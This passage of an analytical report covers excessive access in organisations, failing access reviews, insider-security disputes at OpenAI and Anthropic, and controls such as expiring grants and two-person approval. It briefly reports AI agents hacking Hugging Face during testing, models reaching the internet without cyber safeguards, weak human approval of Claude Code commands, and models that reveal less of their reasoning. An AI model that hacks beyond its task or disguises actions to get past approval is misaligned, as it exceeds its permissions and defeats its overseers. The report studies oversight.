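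The administrator will probably look first at the server's log, which may not help. In the five server programs that Shen and colleagues examined, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places in the code that refuse access wrote nothing to the log under the default settings. The messages that were logged often omitted the refused account, the attempted action, or the file involved. The missing account name matters because a web application often connects to a database under its own account rather than the user's.

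When the administrator has little information, they guess or search for advice. In one forum thread about Apache, a widely used web server, the top-voted answer was to turn off its access control completely. Xu and colleagues found that many of the insecure fixes came from this kind of trial and error.

Trial and error favours broad changes because a narrow fix works only if the administrator has found the right cause, while a broad one often works whatever the cause is. If a refusal has ten equally likely causes and each fix takes ten minutes to test, an administrator who tries narrow fixes one by one will need 5.5 attempts on average, or 55 minutes. Opening the folder to everyone will probably work the first time.

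Failed guesses can also do harm, because if an administrator loosens three settings and only the third one helps, the first two may stay loose. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a user could not download a file and the log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator tried several changes, some of which opened the server to more people. A setting called deny_file, which the message did not mention, had blocked the download.

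In Alice's case, the administrator could write a new rule that gives her access to the 2021 folder alone. It would be easier to give her access to the whole applications folder, which also holds the other years, or to add her to the staff group, which would let her open everything else that staff can. Any of these changes would let her read the 2021 applications, so she will report that the problem is solved. She has no reason to check whether she can now open the 2019 ones too.

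The administrator learns quickly that a fix is too narrow, because the user complains again. Shen and colleagues note that the administrator may learn that a fix is too broad only after an attacker has used it.

### Incentives or missing information

An administrator who could not see that a fix was too broad would give too much access even if they bore the whole loss. This explanation differs from the economic one, in which administrators give too much access because they bear little of the possible loss. Two experiments suggest that missing information accounts for a lot of the excess access.

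In the first study, 32 administrators worked on six real access problems. With the original log messages, 27 of their fixes granted too much access. With messages that Shen and colleagues had improved, only one did, and the administrators needed 64.2% less time to find the cause. In the second study, 11 professionals and nine graduate students worked on five problems, some of them with a tool that lists the possible fixes and the access each would grant. According to Shen and colleagues, 44.0% of fixes were insecure without the tool and 2.0% with it.

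The participants presumably had the same incentives whether or not they had help, so incentives can't explain the difference. But they had no colleague waiting for an answer and no project running late. An administrator under that pressure may see that a fix is too broad and choose it anyway. The same researchers built the tools, chose the problems and ran the experiments.

Better messages would take fairly little effort to write, because most of the missing information in the five programs was already available in the code that produced the message. The developers of several server programs accepted 70 of the 114 log messages that the researchers sent them. The second tool diagnosed 89 of 112 real failures, but it is harder to adopt because someone has to connect it to each program. Even when it works, the administrator has to choose which fix suits the organisation. That requires knowing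 whether Alice should count as staff, which the administrators in the interviews often could not tell.

### Counting access that nobody needs

Some excess access exists before an administrator grants any, because it comes from loose settings in the software they install. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) describes ACtests, a tool that checks which requests a system would newly allow or refuse after a change to its settings. In a trial on 193 ready-made configurations from Docker Hub, a site where developers share packaged software, the tool found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of the configurations. The packages' maintainers had confirmed 54 vulnerabilities, so the final number may be lower than 168.

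It is harder to say how much of the access inside an organisation is excessive. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates from ten specialists in Germany, who put the share of excessive grants in medium-sized and large organisations at 22.8% on average. This figure is an informed guess and may be too high, because six of the ten were consultants, whom companies may be more likely to hire when their access records are already a mess.

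This figure could be consistent with the much higher one from the study of an investment bank, in which 50% to 90% of employees had more access than they should. The bank study counted people, whereas the specialists estimated a share of grants. If each grant has a 22.8% chance of being excessive, independently of the others, someone with three grants has a 54% chance of holding at least one they don't need, and someone with nine has a 90% chance.

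Usage logs allow a more direct measurement. A cloud platform can record each permission a person or program uses, and an administrator can compare that record with the list of permissions granted. Kern (2026) describes transaction logs as an under-utilised source of data for access control. The number of unused permissions found depends heavily on what the administrator counts and for how long, and a company that sells software for removing them has an interest in reporting a large number.

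An unused permission may still be necessary. Someone who covers for a colleague on leave needs that colleague's access for only a few weeks a year, and an engineer may go two years without having to restore a backup. If someone needs a permission once a year on average, at unpredictable times, there is a 78% chance that they won't use it in a given 90 days. An administrator who removes every permission unused for 90 days would therefore remove most permissions of this kind, and one who waits a full year would still remove 37% of them.

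The opposite error is to assume that people need everything they use. When an insider steals files, the log shows that they used their permission to read those files. A log that records only roles will show a role as active even if its holder used only three of its forty permissions. AI agents may make this worse. If an agent tries all 200 machines its owner is allowed to reach, the log will show that the owner uses all 200.

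Usage logs are more useful for identifying access to question than for deciding whether someone still needs it. A reviewer can see from the logs that someone has not opened a folder since March, but still has to find out whether that person will need it in December.

### Why reviewers approve almost everything

Access reviews are supposed to settle such questions, but reviewers seldom remove anything. In one organisation, they removed 1.2% of the grants they checked, according to Baumer and colleagues, who cite *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021). If 22.8% of those grants were excessive, which is the specialists' average, and every removal was correct, the reviewers caught about one excessive grant in 19. The organisation may have had fewer excessive grants than that, but even if the share was 5%, its reviewers would have missed about three quarters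 of them.

A large organisation may have hundreds of reviewers for more than 100,000 access grants. If 250 managers share 100,000 grants, each gets 400. Confirming a grant takes five seconds, so a manager who sets aside a four-hour afternoon can easily confirm all 400. Finding out whether someone still needs a grant takes ten minutes, because the manager has to look up what the role covers and ask the person who holds it. At that rate, the manager can check only 24 grants in the afternoon.

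Confirming all 400 grants takes 33 minutes, which leaves enough time to look into about 20. If 22.8% of the grants are excessive, the manager can expect to find and remove four or five among those 20. The manager approves the other 395 or so, almost 99% of the list, including about 87 excessive ones. Checking every grant properly would have taken 67 hours.

The removal rate here is 1.1%, close to the real 1.2%, but the match is weak evidence because the ten minutes per grant is an assumption. At five minutes per grant, the rate would be about twice as high, still far below 22.8%.

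The manager could instead remove the 380 grants they had no time to check. But about 293 of those are necessary, and their holders would start complaining the next morning. Approval is the better guess for any single grant the manager knows nothing about, so it is hard to stop managers from approving by habit by telling them to be more careful.

Reviewers also face more blame for wrongly removing access than for wrongly approving it. Baumer and colleagues point out that people quickly notice a wrong removal and hold one reviewer responsible, whereas a wrong approval goes unnoticed and everyone who previously approved the same grant shares the blame.

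An organisation may not want to know how poor its access reviews are. In *What's Wrong with Access Control in the Real World?*, Sinclair and Smith describe "organizational doublethink", in which everyone inside knows that the access systems don't work but admitting it could make them liable. A completed review gives auditors what they asked for, whether or not the reviewer read it.

Requiring more effort from reviewers doesn't necessarily help. One specialist interviewed by Baumer and colleagues had required a written note for each grant, and a reviewer entered question marks in every box. Another said that some colleagues filtered the reminder emails and never looked at those emails again. Some organisations run reviews every quarter, although the rules require only one a year, because they fear that too few managers will take part in any single review. The extra reviews give managers more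 to click through and probably make them less willing to read it.

In the older interviews, one administrator sent out access lists every month to catch mistakes early. Bauer and colleagues doubted that this was effective, because two other interviewees who regularly received such lists read them only once or twice a year. When those two did read the lists, they occasionally found people who should not have been on them.

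### Experiments with reviewers

Baumer and colleagues tested how reviewers perform when they have the time and knowledge that the manager in the calculation lacks. They asked 102 students at a German university, most with a background in business informatics and IT security, to play the head of a fictional marketing department. Each student reviewed 160 access grants, half of them excessive. A short document described what each of the department's three teams did, so a careful reader could get every answer right.

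The researchers also varied what the students saw on the screen. One group had to choose "accept" or "reject" for each grant. For the second group, the software preselected "accept" for every grant, and for the third it preselected "reject". Students could change any of the preselected choices.

| Choice already selected | Average time | Grants accepted (correct share: 50%) | Excessive share of the grants that remained |
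|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Accept | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Reject | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

The students did far better than the working reviewers. Across the three groups, they removed on average about 61 of the 80 excessive grants, along with about nine that the department needed. They left about a quarter of the excessive grants in place even though they had all the information and nobody would suffer from a removal. Baumer and colleagues suggest that people prefer to leave things as they are, which would also explain why preselecting "accept" changed so little.

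Preselecting "reject" led students to remove more grants, but differences in accuracy between the groups were too small to distinguish from chance. Two students accepted or rejected everything without thinking, and both kept the choice the software had preselected.

Students who spent more time did not clearly do better, except that the six who finished in six minutes or less did much worse than average. An organisation could treat very fast reviews as a warning sign, although a quick reviewer may just know the department well. The students also judged their own performance fairly accurately, so asking reviewers how confident they are might help identify some of the reviews that need a second look.

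Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, tried to improve the interface used for access reviews. They interviewed people about these reviews and concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the users, their jobs, their access and how the rules have changed over time. They then designed an interface called AuthzMap and compared it with two commercial products in a test with 340 participants. People were faster with AuthzMap in five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

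Reviews therefore became quicker in both experiments, but not much better. Quicker reviews still help, because a manager who spends less time on routine grants can look into more of the doubtful ones. But two of the four people who ran the German experiment worked for the company that sells the review software used in it, and a mock department is much easier to understand than a real one. The students also had good reason to be suspicious because half of the grants were excessive, whereas a manager who has found nothing wrong in the first 50 grants may well stop looking.

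Personal accountability might change this. The survey by Vance, Lowry and Eggett offers some support for the idea, but it measured only stated intentions and was about people who know they are breaking a rule. A manager who confirms 400 grants is following the procedure, usually under their own name, and may not know which are wrong.

### When software suggests the answer

OpenAI uses GPT-4 to suggest roles to staff who request access, and a developer could also use a language model to review old grants. The model could read 400 grants and their usage logs in minutes and pick out the 20 most doubtful for the manager. If 15 of those are excessive, the manager could remove 15 in an afternoon instead of the four or five they would remove without the model.

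How well preselected choices work depends on what reviewers do when those choices are wrong. Baumer and colleagues regrouped their results to compare decisions with correct and incorrect suggestions. With correct suggestions, 17.8% of the remaining grants were excessive, compared with 23.8% with incorrect ones. The students followed the suggestions to some extent but often overruled them. This is encouraging, because even reviewers given consistently wrong suggestions would have left a smaller share of excessive grants than they started with.

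But the students saw the same choice selected for all 160 grants, so they could easily tell that the software wasn't judging each case. A language model that is right 95 times out of 100 and gives a reason each time would be much easier to trust. The specialists feared that reviewers would adopt a recommendation without thinking and repeat its errors throughout the organisation.

Models can also copy the mistakes of the people they imitate. Shen and colleagues describe an older tool that based its suggestions on how administrators had solved problems, and one of its solutions was to give every user full privileges. Language models are trained partly on public forums. *Mapping the Cloud* (2026) analysed about 251,900 posts about security and privacy on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found that insufficient documentation was one of the problems people faced.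 The popular quick fix may appear in such posts more often than the careful one. Past access reviews would also make poor training data, because a model trained to predict managers' decisions will learn to approve nearly everything.

### Which findings should carry over to AI developers

The interviews, the forum cases and the experiments all suggest that people give too much access, or leave it in place, when they can't easily tell what someone needs. The sources differ on how often this happens. The students removed about three quarters of the excess, while the working reviewers may have removed about a twentieth. The students were hardly more skilled than experienced managers, so the difference probably comes from their working conditions. The students had a clear description of every job and did not risk annoying real colleagues.

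Reviewing research access is probably no easier at AI developers than at other companies. A marketing department's work can be described on one page, but a researcher's access needs are hard to predict. The people who control access could therefore be further removed from those who know what it is for than at the universities in the interviews.

The one-sided feedback should also occur at AI developers, because it doesn't depend on the type of organisation. When Anthropic's biological filters were off for eleven months, contractors had no more reason to complain than Alice would have had. If a filter had wrongly blocked all their work, they would probably have complained on the first day.

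The exact percentages are much less likely to apply. The 38.1% comes from people who asked strangers for help with servers, whereas a large AI developer has its own security engineers and can improve its own log messages. Bauer's interviews are from 2009 and were mostly about doors. Some of the problems they describe have close modern equivalents. For example, a door code that several people know is as hard to trace to one person as a shared API key. But one administrator had to change up to ten databases to add or remove one person, and a modern company can automate most of that work.

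The time a review takes depends on the number of grants, so some kinds of access are easier to review than others. If 30 people can copy a model's weights, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of them will finish in five hours. This review can be repeated every month, provided that the reviewer knows the work well enough to judge whether each person needs access. But an AI developer is as short of time as any other large company when it has to review tens of thousands of grants to read code, notes and messages.

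## Testimony and disputes about security, speed and openness

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that the company kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with read access could see technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. They also said that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

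EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) dates the Reuters account to 3 November 2026, about three weeks after prosecutors announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan. Several former employees told Reuters that the hidden recorder had not surprised them.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The staff who complained thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. They worried about the shared repository and about research documents the company kept on GitHub and Slack. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the sandboxes (closed-off environments) where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and OpenAI did not always check the modified versions for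 weaknesses.

Some of those who complained came to believe that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, made a similar claim under his own name, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defences against insiders, criminals and foreign states. It said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

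The two accounts are mostly compatible. A repository can expose dozens of projects without containing any weights, and OpenAI may have tightened its rules because of the complaints. But in its reported reply, OpenAI did not say when it imposed the restrictions or how many people can still read the shared code. An intruder could still reach that code in July 2026. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts that month and used them to reach internal systems, including the repository.

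In August, an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes what seems to be the same effort as a request that a quarter of developers set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI would have given up 25% of the group's output if those engineers moved full time, but only 5% if they each gave one day a week. On 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced plans for another security sprint, in which researchers from a start-up called Cathedral Systems would use OpenAI's models to test its defences.

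### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After an outsider hacked into OpenAI later that year and took details about its GPT-4 model, Aschenbrenner shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

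Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises his account that OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board and then looked for a reason to dismiss him. He had also refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. The supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers, and he says it contained nothing confidential. thezvi warns that this is only one side of the story, but adds that OpenAI had not answered it after more than a week.

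Three people confirmed to Reuters that the memo existed and that he gave it to board members. That supports his account of the warning, but not of his dismissal months later. OpenAI may have fired him to punish him for the warning, or for a leak that it would have punished in anyone. Publishing the brainstorming document would let outsiders judge whether it was as harmless as he says, but OpenAI will not want to publish it if it considers it confidential.

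To reassure people, OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels that were open to the whole company. This implies that every employee could read details about GPT-4 that were worth stealing, which makes the incident a strong example for Aschenbrenner's allies.

### How widely to share research inside a company

People who favour wide access point out that AI research grew up in universities, where scientists discuss unfinished work openly. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture, partly to attract staff and partly because they believe it leads to breakthroughs. A researcher who can read about another team's failed experiment does not have to repeat it. Because research needs are hard to predict, limiting researchers to a list of approved projects would also keep them from some of the most valuable reading.

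Wide access also lets more people notice mistakes. In the May 2025 version of its safety policy, Anthropic promised to share summaries of its reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards with regular staff. A smaller group would get nearly complete versions, to "help us surface relevant technical safety considerations".

Staff can also challenge only the decisions they know about. Months before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. They presumably knew this because they could see how the tests ran. The warning did not change the decision. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship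 on time.

The first argument for narrow access is that a researcher who loses access to a repository still remembers how the model works. Wide access also helps outsiders, because someone who takes over an employee's account can read whatever that employee can. In late October 2026, Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user records.

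Both sides are partly right, and a rough calculation helps to show where each argument applies. In this example, each reader of a design document has a 2% chance of spotting a serious error in it and a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of misusing it, independently of the other readers.

| Number of readers | Chance that someone spots the error | Chance of at least one misuse in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 2% |
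| 200 | 98% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 39% |

In an invented example, going from 50 readers to 200 makes it much more likely that someone will catch an error in a document. The next 800 readers hardly improve that chance but make misuse about four times as likely. The pattern should hold widely, because a company needs to find an error only once, while every reader adds some risk of misuse. The argument that more readers catch more errors therefore supports opening a document to several teams, but rarely to the whole company.

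It takes more than one person to challenge a risky decision, though, because an executive can easily ignore one worried employee. Even two did not achieve much in the Hugging Face case. A plan to skip a safety test is also less useful to a thief than a model's design, so a company could tell all its staff about such plans and restrict designs to a small group. Anthropic made a similar distinction for outsiders in October 2026, when it agreed to give people from METR, the evaluation nonprofit, "employee-like access". Anthropic's staff may share information with them, except in a few categories such as model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak.

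That line is hard to maintain when the design itself is the safety problem. In the summer of 2026, some AI researchers were discussing models that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. People who wanted to argue against such models had to discuss how they worked.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all safety researchers at OpenAI, were among those people. They wanted companies to preserve the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on using this text to monitor models, and Wang co-authored it. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October 2026.

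Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, gives the fullest account of the events before the three researchers' dismissal. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings.

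Korbak and Balesni both had work reasons to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to help METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Balesni was drafting a proposal that companies should not build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sending it.

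OpenAI's public explanations have been brief. It first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted by thezvi. On 9 October, after the researchers published an open letter, the company said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express. It added that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns and that it remained "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. It later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", again without details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

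The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Associated Press (2026) reported that Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers also wrote in their letter that they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

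| Matter | Agreed | Disputed | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal chats | Korbak and Balesni used Signal, which OpenAI had not approved | Whether they sent anyone sensitive information | Which information OpenAI has in mind |
| Article about Astra | OpenAI investigated a leak | Little: the three and Greenblatt deny being the source, and OpenAI has not publicly said they were | Who the source was |
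| Executive's mailbox | Wang had access to it | Whether her use of it was misconduct | How often she opened messages |
| Reason for the dismissals | All three had pressed for more outside scrutiny | Whether that influenced the decision | The further "breach of trust" |

Unapproved use of Signal could be a real offence even if the messages were harmless. Disappearing messages prevent a company from checking what its staff told outsiders, and an investigator looking for a leak would naturally be suspicious of them. They also limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone, and Korbak is right to call them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says that Signal was not the only reason for the firings. Without knowing the other reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the firings were proportionate.

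### Access to an executive's mailbox

Wang's dismissal is the one that concerns an access grant. By her account, OpenAI gave her access to an executive's mailbox to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, nearly a year before she lost her job, she asked the IT department to remove it. IT did not, and she could not remove it herself. Her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own, and in September she opened a sensitive one by mistake. She says she told the executive immediately and asked IT again to end the access.

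She also says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. The *Journal* paraphrased a spokeswoman as saying that the company "didn't have a problem with the access itself". This could mean that OpenAI considered the grant legitimate but objected to what Wang did with it, or that the mailbox played only a small part in the decision.

If Wang's account is right, OpenAI left excess access in place after its holder had asked for it to be removed. In most such cases, a reviewer has to guess whether someone still needs access, but here the holder had already said they didn't. An expiry date would have ended the access without anyone having to act, as it would have with xAI's leaked keys.

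Whether "repeatedly" is accurate may depend on how OpenAI counted. Mail apps fetch new messages automatically from every account on a phone. An app that checks a mailbox every 15 minutes will connect to it about 35,000 times in a year, even if its owner never opens a message. A log of connections would then make it look as if Wang had snooped persistently. A log of opened messages might show that Wang opened just one by mistake, or that Wang opened many, which would make OpenAI's position much stronger.

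Three records would do much to settle the dispute: Wang's first request to IT, the log of messages opened and her note to the executive. OpenAI should have all three, and it could publish the dates without revealing what any email said. It says it generally keeps employment matters private, as most employers do. Publishing might also expose it to a lawsuit, but the policy leaves Wang unable to clear her name.

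Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, asked in a letter on 29 October what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, Constantin reported. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of 13 November.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and another evaluation group, Apollo Research. The agreements give some support to OpenAI's claim that it did not fire the researchers to keep outsiders away. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has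 refused to confirm something.

That condition protects OpenAI from having rumours published as findings. It also gives the company a say over testimony from its own staff, who may already be nervous. Wang said she feared employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

### Whom Anthropic's security standard leaves out

The main dispute about insiders at Anthropic concerns a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards according to how dangerous a model might be. The policy's third tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), includes a security standard meant to protect model weights from most attackers. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded from the attackers it covered were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", the kind a foreign government might recruit. On 14 May, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated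 insiders" and called the change "a minor revision". About a week later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

In this policy, a sophisticated insider is anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request time-limited access to them. All other staff are basic insiders. The categories depend on access rather than skill, so the policy would class a careless junior engineer who can request an afternoon's access as sophisticated and a trained spy in the finance department as basic.

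Under this definition, the strength of the standard depends on how many people can request access to the weights. At a company of 1,000 people where 400 can request access, the standard covers the other 600. If the company cuts the 400 to 30, the same standard covers 970. Anthropic's policy does not give the number of people who can request access, so outsiders cannot tell whether the footnote excludes a few specialists or most of the technical staff.

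According to critics at the time, Anthropic argued that theft accounts for little of the danger that ASL-3 addresses, because an amateur who wants help with a biological weapon is more likely to misuse a public chatbot than to obtain stolen weights. The company also argued that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's work do not depend on theft. If that is right, strict controls on its engineers would slow them down without making the public much safer.

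The critics answered that someone might steal the weights for commercial reasons and that copies could then spread to people with worse intentions. A less careful competitor could also use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The critics added that hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not protected against its own engineers may not be well protected against criminals, whom the standard still covers.

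The critics were also suspicious of the timing, because Anthropic had little reason to loosen the old standard days before a major release if it already met it. They acknowledged there were innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep. They also thought most other developers had weaker policies.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 gives the suspicion some support. In it, Anthropic wrote that sophisticated insiders "remain out of scope" because its security still fell short. Anthropic probably could not have claimed to stop such people nine months earlier either. If so, a literal reading of the old wording might have required it to delay Claude Opus 4 or find a temporary fix. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed the wording because of the release date. It may honestly have concluded that the old wording demanded more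 than the risk justified.

Although the standard excludes these insiders, the same report lists controls that would hinder an engineer with access, including a second employee's approval for access requests and limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop a determined engineer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the 2026 version of the policy commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do, and the exclusion of these insiders remains part of that commitment.

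### How far testimony can show commercial pressure

Witnesses are more reliable about what a company did than about why it did it. Reuters' sources agreed about OpenAI's shared repository, and the company's reply qualified their description without denying it. The sources inferred from managers' responses that those managers put the race with rivals first. But an employee whose security project is turned down can't tell from the answer alone whether the manager is rushing to beat Google, thinks the risk is small, or has lost track of the request.

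The executives' reported reply about shipping on time is better evidence, because it gives a reason. But it reached the public indirectly, from the people involved to *The New York Times* and then to a letter from members of Congress. An executive could have mentioned timing as one consideration among several. The original message, if there was one, would be stronger evidence than these retellings.

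The people who speak out are not a random sample of employees. Former employees may have left because they were unhappy, while current ones risk losing their jobs and often shares, despite any protection from whistleblower law. If 1% of a company's 3,000 employees think its security is reckless, a reporter could still find 30 people who say so. Five sources are therefore enough to show that the concerns were real, but not that they were common.

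Vague testimony is also hard to interpret. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half stayed anonymous. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers offered few details, which they blamed on confidentiality agreements. OpenAI had previously threatened to take back stock grants from departing staff who would not cooperate, a policy that Altman later dropped. Such a threat would make it hard to tell people with damaging evidence from people with none.

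Companies hold most of the records and release few of them. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) complained in September that OpenAI had not given him the logs he requested about the Hugging Face attack. ITHome's *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对*, a Chinese news report, says that OpenAI blacked out nearly half of an audit report by METR and Redwood. Some of the redactions were probably necessary for security, but a company might also black out findings that are merely embarrassing.

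Even the people involved are unsure about OpenAI's motives. Balesni, who knows much more about the episode than any outsider, said he believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Later he said that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

A company's sacrifices are often more informative than what people say about it. When OpenAI moved engineers to security work in August 2026, it accepted some delay to its products. DePue's claim that AI leaders cannot trade speed for security is therefore too strong, at least for a company that has just had a public scandal. Commercial pressure can also favour security, because a serious theft could ruin a stock market listing like those OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. Warnings from before the scandal matter most for the accusation. Testing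 it would require the security proposals that staff made in those years, the delay each would have caused and managers' written reasons for refusing.

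## Controls on granting, using and removing access

A launch deadline gives almost everyone involved a reason to skip access controls. Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot on Thursday. On Tuesday, an engineer notices that it refuses harmless questions about school chemistry. The cause could be the system prompt, which is already live for a few early customers, or the filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons. The engineer asks for permission to edit the live prompt and to turn off the filter for a test.

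A company with good controls would treat these as two requests and handle them, and what follows, roughly like this:

| Step | Who decides | What expires | What the company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the live prompt | The prompt's owner | The right to submit edits, at 6 p.m. on Wednesday | The reason, the scope and the end time |
| The edit | A second engineer | Nothing: the edit stays until someone replaces it | The text before and after, and both names |
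| Switching off the filter | A safety officer outside the launch team | The exemption, after four hours | The test account, the model version and every exchange |
| An urgent repair after the launch | The engineer on call, alone | Emergency access, after one hour | The stated reason and every action |
| Access review | The prompt's owner | Any grant the owner does not confirm | Each decision and the reason for it |
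| The engineer's move to another team | No one: the move triggers removal | All access from the old job | A test showing that the old login and keys no longer work |

### Before the launch

When an engineer needs to edit a live prompt, the prompt's owner can grant access that expires at a set time, after which the software that checks permissions refuses the engineer's edits. This prevents access from outlasting the work. If the engineer needs to edit live prompts for four hours a month, removing access the rest of the time cuts the period in which a thief could use a stolen login by more than 99%. The time limit does much less to stop a malicious engineer, who can do the harm within those four hours.

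An engineer who needs access for an upcoming launch may ask for a month in case the date slips. The owner approving the request has little reason to refuse, because a shorter grant could expire while the engineer still needs it. A short default, with a second approval for anything longer, makes long grants harder to get. Shorter grants necessarily reduce the time that access is open, but the claim that time limits reduce misuse is supported only by argument.

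Before an edit to a product's prompt is released, a second engineer compares the old prompt with the new one and approves the change. The release software has to refuse any edit without this approval, or the rule depends on people choosing to follow it. Two-person approval stops one person from changing the product alone, as someone did at xAI. It doesn't stop two people who agree to misuse their access, or a second person who approves without reading. An engineer working at night to meet a deadline will probably ask whoever answers fastest, which is likely to be a colleague with the same deadline.

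Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives some evidence of how carefully people approve actions. Employees who use Claude Code, its programming agent, usually have to approve any command not on their allowed list. Anthropic wrote that this check appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and users stop being careful. Most users also let the agent change code without asking for approval. These employees were checking a program's work, but people who review their colleagues' edits may well become careless in the same way after reading many harmless ones.

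A company could measure how well two-person approval works by planting bad edits, blocking their release and counting how many the second engineers catch. If they miss ten out of 50, they catch about 80% of edits of that kind. Until a company publishes such a test, claims about the effect of two-person approval on misuse also rest on argument alone.

Exempting an account from the filter needs a separate decision because an engineer who can judge the wording of a prompt may not know what the filter blocks. A safety officer grants the exemption for one test account and leaves logging on. The separate decision keeps the exemption from being approved unnoticed as part of a larger request, but it doesn't make the test environment safe. In the three hacking incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, the models were intentionally running without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside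 company's test environment gave them internet access. The officer should therefore approve the exemption and the environment together, after someone has checked that the environment is isolated.

Under pressure to launch, staff can end up granting a much broader exemption than they need. Switching off the filter for the whole service may take a minute, while setting up a separate test account takes an hour. Afterwards, people are reluctant to change a setting on a system that works. Anthropic's eleven months without biological filters show how long an exemption can last without anyone approving it. This example doesn't show how many such gaps a separate approval would prevent, so the case for requiring one also rests on reasoning.

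### After the launch

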